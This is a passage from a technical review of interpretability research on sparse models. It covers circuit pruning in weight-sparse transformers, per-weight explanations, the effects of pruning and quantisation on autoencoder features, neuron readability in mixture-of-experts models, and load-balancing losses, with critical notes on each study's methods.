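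Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of the 77 pruning runs that had done well on the original sentences, many produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. Those circuits were reversing the second name's gender, a shortcut that the complete model evidently wasn't using.

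Pruning can do this because it changes the model. It can switch off nodes in a great many combinations, and some happen to push the output in the right direction. Removing nodes also weakens the signal before the final normalisation step, which then amplifies whatever remains. When Drori held this amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, and used a harsher version of that method than Gao and colleagues did. Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore don't disprove the 16-fold difference. But Gao and colleagues say their own circuits fail a stricter test, in which setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any value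 it takes on ordinary text should not affect the result.

Other kinds of model have small circuits too. Korznikov and colleagues, who limited active neurons instead of connections, needed a median of 12 neurons to reproduce a single prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the feed-forward neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. These counts can't be ranked against those of Gao and colleagues because the units differ. They do suggest that a short list of nodes is weak evidence of understanding unless it also predicts the intact model's behavior on inputs not used in the search.

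### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one explanation across all of a model's text.

They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured the share $r$ of the lost performance that came back. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, which gave a second share, $v$:

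$$\text{score}=\min(r,\,1-v)$$

If the rule recovers 90% of the loss and its opposite recovers 15%, the score is 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count, since it could recover the loss without explaining anything.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
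| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same text. Repeated testing widened the gap between them, which suggests that many of the dense model's apparent explanations were due to chance. Part of the gap may also exist because hardly any single weight in the dense models had a large effect on predictions, so one weight may be too small a unit to explain in those models.

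Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also had no reliable rule. The rules that passed rarely involved more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and they describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They can still add detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

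### Bringing sparsity to existing models

Since sparse models are unlikely to compete with dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to interpret existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention and feed-forward step. A run could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and training pushed its output to match the dense model's predictions.

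An auditor can change a readable node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. When Gao and colleagues switched the node for quotation type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, both in a four-layer model. The researchers suggest building translations between sparse and dense models only for narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception, which would need much less computation than translating a whole model.

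In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix $W$ of a finished model with a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$, so they don't need to train a second model. They treat the intermediate values between $A$ and $B$ as the units of a circuit. They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, then briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had nearly the same loss as a sparse model trained from scratch (3.44 against 3.45), and the process used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion.

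On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, or even improved it. That model kept about a third of its weights, so these results are weak evidence about the far sparser models of Gao and colleagues. A better-controlled comparison showed that the sparse connections, and not the splitting alone, made the circuits smaller. Splitting one of GPT-2's matrices into two dense matrices that together reproduced it exactly gave circuits with more connections.

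### Fewer links between words

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the weights dense and penalized attention between tokens. They took models that were already trained, gave each pair of tokens in each attention head a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the models further to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. The penalty automatically strengthens when the loss is under the limit and weakens when it is over.

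| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

OLMo's perplexity rose by about 5%, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. Explaining 90% of a model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads than before, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of letters, for instance, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9.

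The one exception was the task of picking a year later than a given one. When the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over the whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that it uses different circuits for different examples. If so, the task as a whole is harder to summarise, even though each answer is easier to trace.

The models trained with the penalty were compared with the original models, even though OLMo had 400,000 more training steps than its original and GPT-2 had 1.2 million more. A model given the same extra training without the penalty would have been a better control. The penalty is still the most likely cause of differences this large. However, it affects only the links between tokens and leaves the feed-forward neurons as densely connected as before.

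Draye and colleagues also traced how features influence one another in GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate the feed-forward layers. In the sparse model, one-sixteenth as many pairs of tokens accounted for 90% of a typical link between features. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, such transcoders can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. The explanation then matches the model's behaviour but does not show how the model produces it.

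### Charging for long connections

Brains pay for the length of their wiring as well as for the number of connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought this idea to artificial networks under the name brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a penalty for each weight $w_{ij}$ in proportion to the distance $d_{ij}$ it spans:

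$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

A weight of 2 adds 6 to the penalty if its connection spans a distance of 3, but 2 if it spans a distance of 1. An ordinary L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. Gradual changes to weights can't easily move a neuron to a better place, so the training procedure also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens their connections.

In small networks trained on tasks such as simple formulas, neurons that worked together gathered into modules visible in a diagram. This helps people decide where to look first, which sparsity alone doesn't do. But the diagram doesn't show what each module computes, and the researchers could check it more easily on these tasks because they knew the tasks' structure in advance.

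### Pruning and rounding to save computation

Developers also remove weights from models to make them smaller or faster, though usually far fewer than Gao and colleagues did. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, an early test, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from the image model ResNet-50 and retrained it from an early point in training. After each round, they counted the units whose activity overlapped with a labelled concept, such as an object or texture.

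Frankle and Bau found that accuracy and the number of interpretable units changed little until fewer than about 17% of the weights remained, and then both declined. Pruning did not make units easier to interpret at any stage. This doesn't contradict the results on sparse transformers, because Frankle and Bau examined single units, not circuits, and their networks kept a much larger share of their weights than the sparse transformers did.

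Labels from the original model became less reliable, though. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. An auditor who reused the old labels would have been right about only a little over half of the originally interpretable units.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning and looked for features with matching directions. Rare features survived best. In Llama 3.2 1B with 30% of its weights removed by a method that takes activations into account, 96% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 57% of the most common fifth. That model was still usable, but many of the other pruned models were not. The same pruning raised Gemma 3 1B's perplexity from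 64 to 822.

Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. If the autoencoders trained before and after pruning had the same starting point, some features may have matched for that reason alone. Rare features would be the most likely to do so, because training adjusts them least often.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same autoencoder to Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding its weights from 16 bits to fewer. In the table, a feature survives if its activations correlate above 0.9 with the originals on the same text, and counts as damaged if the correlation is below 0.5.

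| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than before, yet almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed these changes. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods might preserve more features at 4 bits.

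Other measures changed less. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that quantising models to 4 or 8 bits hardly changes how many neurons never fire, and that its effect on how many neurons duplicate one another varies by model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes research on the internal workings of quantised models as still preliminary.

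Temporary compression can also help an auditor. In the thesis *On the utility and effects of efficiency in artificial neural networks*, Iofinova (2026) found that pruning a model separately for each example can improve methods for interpreting it, but that permanent pruning made image models more biased.

Duan kept the autoencoder fixed, so the survival rates measure whether an auditor's existing labels still apply, not whether the rounded model is harder to interpret. A new autoencoder might find equally clear features in the rounded model. Someone who audits a model at full precision would still need to repeat the work on the compressed version that people use.

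## Do neurons in mixture-of-experts models carry fewer meanings?

Limiting how many experts run on each token saves computation, unlike limiting connections. The limit on experts is the efficiency pressure here, and the auditor tries to interpret the neurons inside the experts.

### Why routing might separate features

A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide layer in which most neurons are off, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Let $z_i$ be the activations of expert $i$'s neurons and $W_i$ the weights that turn them into the expert's output. Then

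$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i W_i z_i=\begin{bmatrix}W_1&\cdots&W_N\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}g_1z_1\\ \vdots\\ g_Nz_N\end{bmatrix}$$

A mixture-of-experts layer with eight experts of 2,048 neurons each has 16,384 neurons. If two experts are active for each token, at least 12,288 of those neurons are zero. Korznikov and colleagues found neurons easiest to describe in layers that were both wide and sparsely active. In a mixture-of-experts layer, however, the zeros come in blocks because whole experts are inactive, and nearly every neuron inside an active expert may be nonzero.

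Suppose that a dense layer uses one neuron for both chemical formulas and French poems. If a router sends the two kinds of text to different experts, no single neuron receives both, and the two features can't interfere inside an expert. But the router sends whole tokens to experts, so when a token is in French, inside quotation marks and about music, all three features go to the same experts. Routing therefore does little to reduce interference between features that occur together. It can separate features that rarely occur together, which are the ones that a dense network can put on one neuron with the least harm to its predictions.

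### Fewer features per dimension in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding a router and several experts to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert has its own small hidden layer and produces its own reconstruction of the input. The output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' reconstructions.

In one comparison, the input had 20 features of steadily falling importance, each present 10% of the time. A dense network with six dimensions stored ten of them, and a mixture of three two-dimensional experts stored eight. Features in the mixture could overlap only with others in the same expert, while any two features in the dense network could overlap.

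The main comparison used 100 equally important features and gave every model 20 dimensions in total.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 | Most |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | Fewer |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | Fewer still |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | Fewest |

The dense model stored more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures tended to stay near one feature per dimension. The paper attributes this to sparser routing, but the share of active experts was nearly the same in all three mixtures (20% or 25%). The mixtures differed in how many experts they had and how finely they divided the dimensions.

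The measure itself also leaves some doubt about the trend among the mixtures. It is

$$\frac1k\sum_{e}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of experts used per input, $m$ is the number of dimensions per expert, and $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of expert $e$'s squared weights, roughly the number of features it stores. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives an ordinary average. The routing weights add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would by itself halve the score for 10 experts and cut it to a fifth for 20. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the one with four experts, where $k$ is 1.

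The dense model rebuilt the input more accurately than the mixtures did, however rare the features were. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this advantage to superposition, but the dense model also used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the mixtures used four or five.

They then tested whether mixtures switch between dropping, sharing and dedicating as abruptly as dense toy networks do. With two or three experts, one active at a time, the sharp boundaries mostly disappeared. One expert usually stored the most important feature more cleanly, and the mixtures were less likely to drop a feature. In this experiment, each expert was as large as the whole dense network, so the mixtures had more total room for features and less need to drop any.

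Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", not "with one feature per neuron", so their result doesn't show that an auditor could interpret the neurons. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

Plenty of overlap also remained. In a larger test, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature free of overlap, and experts stored about 0.7 overlap-free features on average. A mixture could in principle avoid overlap completely by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together, but this would take 161,700 experts if up to three of 100 features can be active at once.

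### Probing the neurons of language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language) and program code, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in each layer of the dense models and each expert of the mixtures. They then reported the best result for each concept.

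The mixtures scored higher for nearly every concept than dense models that use about as many parameters per token. The gap was widest when probes used a single neuron, and the mixtures often scored almost as well with one neuron as with many. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture with about 7 billion parameters that uses 1 billion per token, also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many per token. Mixtures with sparser routing scored higher too. Mixtral-8x7B, which had the least sparse routing of the six, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had the sparsest.

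Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic. But their method, k-sparse probing, can give a neuron a good score for one meaning even if the neuron has others.

### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The method may favour mixtures because it selects their best result from many more candidates and tests each candidate on fewer tokens. The table assumes that the router spreads the 5,000 tokens evenly over the experts, and that a quarter of the tokens go into the test set, as in the study.

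| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 experts | about 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 experts | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 experts | about 80 |

Suppose the best neuron in every Qwen3 expert had a true accuracy of 80%. By luck alone, the highest-scoring of 6,144 experts would typically classify about 95% of its test tokens correctly, while the highest-scoring layer in a 36-layer dense model would reach only about 82%. The bias from selecting the highest score could therefore be large, and it would grow as routing becomes sparser, as the reported scores do. This calculation doesn't estimate the actual bias, because real experts differ in quality and their errors aren't independent. The study describes no separate data for choosing the highest-scoring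 expert, so its reported scores probably include some of this bias.

Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This is partly fair, because an expert's neurons do nothing on other tokens. But a neuron in a dense model scores lower if it misses a LaTeX subscript, while a neuron in an expert doesn't lose points for subscripts that the router sends to other experts.

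The filter can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. If a share $p$ of an expert's tokens are positive, a probe that ignores the neurons and always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

That is 0.67 for a balanced set, but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens are positive. Routers tend to send related tokens to the same expert, so some experts may well receive sets this unbalanced. A high score would then reflect how the router sorts tokens and be weak evidence about the neuron. The appendices include no probes of randomly chosen experts, no tests with shuffled labels and no correction for class balance.

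The comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-7B roughly controls for total parameters, but OLMoE has about three times as many neurons (1.05 million against 350,000), and they are smaller. The models also differ in training data and training length. Training length alone could matter, because Yang and colleagues found that single neurons kept getting better at predicting facts about a chessboard even after a model's loss had stopped improving.

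A fairer comparison would train dense and mixture models on the same text for the same number of steps, and test them on the same tokens. It would treat each mixture layer as one wide layer, with zeros for the experts that don't run. It would choose the best neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another, and check how well the router's decision alone predicts the concept. Finding out whether neurons have fewer meanings would also require describing randomly chosen neurons over their whole range of activation. Until someone does this, the probing results are weak evidence that sparse routing makes neurons easier to read, and weaker evidence that increasing the sparsity helps further.

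### MoE-X: sparse activity inside the experts

Yang and colleagues' chess experiments come closer to a fair comparison. Their dense and standard mixture models use the same number of parameters per token. They trained eight-layer models on written records of games and checked the neurons against 768 facts about the board, one for each kind of piece on each square. In these tests, they treated each mixture layer as one wide layer. The coverage score is the F1 score of the neuron that best predicts each fact, averaged over all the facts. The reconstruction score measures how well one can rebuild the board from neurons that predict a fact with at least 95% precision.

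MoE-X changes a standard mixture-of-experts model in two ways. Its experts use ReLU neurons, whose outputs are often exactly zero, and its router favours experts estimated to have few active neurons. The router makes this estimate from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture, two of eight experts active | 0.424 | 0.734 |
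| The same, with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| The same, with ReLU neurons only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both changes | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models predicted the games about equally well. The standard mixture's lead over the dense model is better evidence that routing helps than the probing results are, because both models were trained on the same data. But the mixture has 16,384 neurons in the layer and the dense model has 4,096, and both scores depend on finding a good neuron for each fact. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The setups may not be fully comparable, but the result suggests that extra width could explain much of the mixture's advantage.

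Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from the ReLU neurons, which reduced the number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. This gain therefore came more from sparse activity within experts than from sparse routing.

The results also depend on how training starts. MoE-X began as copies of a trained dense model. A dense model whose training continued for the same number of steps scored 0.377 on coverage and 0.674 on reconstruction, well below MoE-X. When Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.398 and 0.657, which is higher than that dense model on coverage but slightly lower on reconstruction. They suggest that its experts were undertrained, since each learns from only about a quarter of the tokens.

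On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X did worse than a standard mixture (a perplexity of 19.4 against 18.4) but better than the dense GPT-2 (22.8), which uses fewer parameters per token. The larger MoE-X did better than the standard mixture (14.8 against 15.4), so the design doesn't clearly hurt performance. Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and tested the descriptions on weak as well as strong activations. The smaller MoE-X scored about the same as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and the larger one scored higher. Choosing neurons at random avoids selecting only the best ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

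### Monet: 262,144 experts in every layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to make experts so numerous that each could hold a single concept. Storing 262,144 complete experts per layer would take far too much memory, so they stored 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and let every pair form an expert:

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_ix+b_i)+c_j$$

Here $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the lower half, $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the upper half, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts. A second version splits each expert lengthwise instead.

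This saving weakens the argument that experts keep features separate. In the version shown in the equation, each expert has the same neurons as 511 others and differs from them only in how it maps those neurons to its output, so two features sent to different experts can still share a neuron. In Yang and colleagues' chess test, the better version of Monet scored 0.312 on coverage and 0.528 on reconstruction, both below the dense model. They suspect that the shared parts keep the experts from working independently.

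Park and colleagues also show experts that respond to American states or chemical compounds, and a pair that distinguishes the "Bay" in "Bay Area" from the one in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, but the researchers also removed experts to see what the model lost. In a model trained on code, removing the experts most associated with Python lowered the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points for five other languages. In a general model, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, without lowering the model's average benchmark score.

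These experiments show that an auditor can find and remove a broad ability, which is useful even if the neurons are hard to read. They don't show that each expert holds one concept, because the Python experts could each mix many features of Python. An earlier paper on image models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), has a similar limit. It reports that removing one expert affected accuracy on fewer classes when the model had more experts, but a class such as "dog" can involve many features.

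Monet performed slightly worse than dense models. At three sizes, its better version averaged 0.453, 0.478 and 0.511 on eight benchmarks, while dense models with slightly fewer parameters averaged 0.463, 0.484 and 0.520.

### The experts' outputs still mix

Even if routing separates features inside the experts, every active expert adds its output to the same residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mixes the features again. They trained dense and mixture models on the same 10 billion tokens of science and code, with computation per token matched to within 4%. They also trained a variant in which each of 768 experts reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one entry of it.

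A language model described what each entry of the layer's output responds to, using the passages where its value was highest, and then rated how well the description fitted new passages. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit almost anything, so the researchers also rated each set of passages against a description of a different entry. If the right description scores $r$ and the wrong one $q$, the final score is

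$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

The test was repeated with the output's directions randomly rotated. If training had given the original entries their own meanings, rotation should lower the score.

| Model | Loss | Score for original entries | Score after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| One output entry per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

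The standard mixture predicted text best, but its output entries were no easier to read than random directions, and harder to read than the dense model's. The right descriptions scored 0.630, higher than in the dense model, so poor descriptions don't explain the low readability score. It was low because the wrong descriptions also scored 0.495, which means that many entries responded to similar passages. Mankash and colleagues measured the layer's output, not the neurons inside its experts, so this finding doesn't contradict the results for neurons. They also tested readability in only one trained model of each kind.

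A smaller experiment shows that the mixing happens in the output, after routing. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the models had to infer from one noisy pattern to predict another. The routers in both kinds of mixture learned to sort examples by cause almost equally well, but only the variant with separate outputs kept the causes apart in what it wrote to the residual stream. An auditor who reads the residual stream of a standard mixture may therefore see little of the router's sorting.

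Separate outputs made the entries about as readable as features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489. The variant ran almost as fast as the dense model and predicted text slightly better. But its perplexity was about 11.2, compared with 9.2 for the standard mixture. Some of that difference may come from size, since the standard mixture had a third more parameters.

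## What do experts specialise in, and does load balancing get in the way?

A mixture-of-experts model wastes capacity if its router keeps choosing the same few experts, so developers add another efficiency pressure, a penalty for uneven use of the experts. The auditor in this section tries to interpret the router's choices by treating each expert as a unit with a role a person could describe. If one expert handled chemistry and another French, a list of active experts would roughly summarise what the model was doing.

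### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Experts start with random weights, and some happen to be slightly more useful than others. The router sends more tokens to those experts, and an expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so their advantage grows. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes two resulting problems. Rarely used experts get too little training signal, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks. Developers usually place experts on different chips, so the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

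The OLMoE paper compares training with and without a penalty on uneven use of experts. Without the penalty, the router in the first layer at first sent every token to a single expert, then began to use a second, while the others stayed almost idle. After only a few billion tokens, the model trained with the penalty predicted text better than the one trained without it, so balancing improves the model as well as keeping the hardware busy.

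### The load-balancing loss

The usual penalty is an auxiliary loss, computed over a batch of tokens:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it assigns to that expert. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. Two experts split the code tokens equally, and the other two split the prose tokens equally. The router always assigns a probability of 1 to the expert it selects, so $P_i = f_i$.

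| Batch | Shares of the four experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half code, half prose | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |
| Code only | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 4 × (2 × 1/4) = 2 |
| Prose only | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 4 × (2 × 1/4) = 2 |
| Any text, with a collapsed router | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

When $P_i = f_i$, the loss can't go below 1. Averaged over both kinds of text, this router is perfectly balanced and its loss is 1. On a batch of code alone, the loss is 2, so training penalises the router for having specialised experts.

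The shares $f_i$ are counts, which don't change smoothly with the weights, so training acts on the probabilities $P_i$ instead. It pushes each $P_i$ down in proportion to $Nf_i$. On code alone, $Nf_i$ is 2 for each code expert and 0 for each prose expert, so the router learns to send some of the code to the prose experts. On the mixed batch, $Nf_i$ is 1 for every expert. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these equal pushes cancel out and the router doesn't change.

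### Balancing over small batches or large ones

Large training runs divide each batch among many chips, and one chip may process only a few sequences of text, often all of the same kind. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open-source training software computed the load-balancing loss separately on each chip and then averaged the results. In the example, every chip would compute a loss of 2 even if the whole batch were perfectly balanced.

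Their remedy is to have the chips share counts. A chip with only code then uses $f_i = 1/4$ for every expert and its own probabilities of ½, ½, 0 and 0. Its loss is 4 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 1. The chips exchange only one number per expert. If there are too few chips to hold the whole batch at once, the software can add up the counts over several steps.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches at three model sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

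| Total parameters (active per token) | Sequences used for balancing | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 15 billion (2.5 billion) | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion (6.6 billion) | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

The balancing method also affected specialisation. With small-batch balancing, the router chose experts at similar rates for code, maths and English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instructions shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were among the most used for code. These figures measure which text the router sent to each expert, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the specialisation more rigorously.

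A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's share, which could have explained the gain in performance. To check, the researchers estimated the shares from a random sample of the whole batch that was no bigger than one chip's portion. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the full batch, so the gain came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Weakening the small-batch loss instead, by cutting its weight to a half or an eighth, improved perplexity by only about 0.01.

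Switching from balancing over 2 sequences to 512 a tenth of the way through training gave only a little over half the improvement of using 512 from the start. Routers seem to settle early, so a developer can't easily add specialisation to a finished model by changing the loss.

Global balancing slows training because the load on each chip can still be uneven at any moment. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly. Adding back a small-batch loss at 1% of the main one's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and barely affected perplexity. Two efficiency pressures therefore conflict, because using all the parameters well requires balance over the whole batch, while keeping every chip busy requires balance at each step.

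Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on specialisation more directly in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each MoE layer had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. Their purity score is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It excludes tokens that occur in every language, such as digits and punctuation.

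Across 98 configurations, balancing load over more sequences gave a better combination of purity and even use of experts, while the balancing method made little difference. A rule that drops tokens when an expert exceeds a fixed load prevented specialisation. In models with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over more sequences also improved predictions, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers, but the researchers didn't measure purity in those models.

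In the experiment, forcing every token to go to its own language's experts gave worse predictions than letting the router learn where to send them. Forcing only the half of tokens most typical of their language, and letting the router place the rest, gave the best predictions. Even with data chosen to suit domain experts, a good router sent much of the text to experts outside its domain.

### Adjusting the router instead of the loss

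A balancing loss can interfere with the main task, because it changes the weights for reasons unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced it with an adjustable bias $b_i$ for each expert. The router picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score. After every batch, the software updates the biases:

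$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\text{average load}-\text{load of expert } i)$$

Suppose $u$ is 0.001, and a token scores 0.60 for an overloaded expert and 0.58 for an underused one. After 11 batches, the biased scores are 0.589 and 0.591, so the token goes to the underused expert. The layer still weights that expert's output by the original 0.58, so the bias affects only which experts run.

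In a model with 3 billion parameters, balancing with biases instead of a loss reduced perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92 and cut the busiest expert's load from 52% above average to 4% above. But this method, like the loss, depends on how many sequences the load is measured over. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases using counts from 4 sequences, perplexity was 8.52, worse than with the balancing loss. With 512 sequences it was 8.08, close to the loss's 8.04. Falke and colleagues also found the two methods about equal when both balanced over the whole batch.

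Developers now often combine biases with a balancing loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of large Chinese models, describes using a slight loss within each sequence, which prevents extreme imbalance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a relatively strong sequence-level loss, intended to keep the experts balanced on text unlike the training data. Beam's developers also shrink the bias updates as training proceeds, because routing can become unstable late in training. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a newer method that calculates the biases directly from the scores in the whole batch.

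A sequence-level loss penalises the same specialisation that was penalised in the code-only batch example, though giving the loss a small weight limits the damage. Qiu and colleagues' test of adding a weak small-batch loss suggests that performance hardly suffers, but they didn't measure specialisation in that test. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may need its experts to specialise unevenly, while the hardware runs best with an even load.

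In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 assigns each token to experts using a fixed formula based on the token's vocabulary ID, rather than learned routing. An auditor who lists the active experts in those layers therefore learns nothing beyond which token it was.

### Domains, words or narrow tasks?

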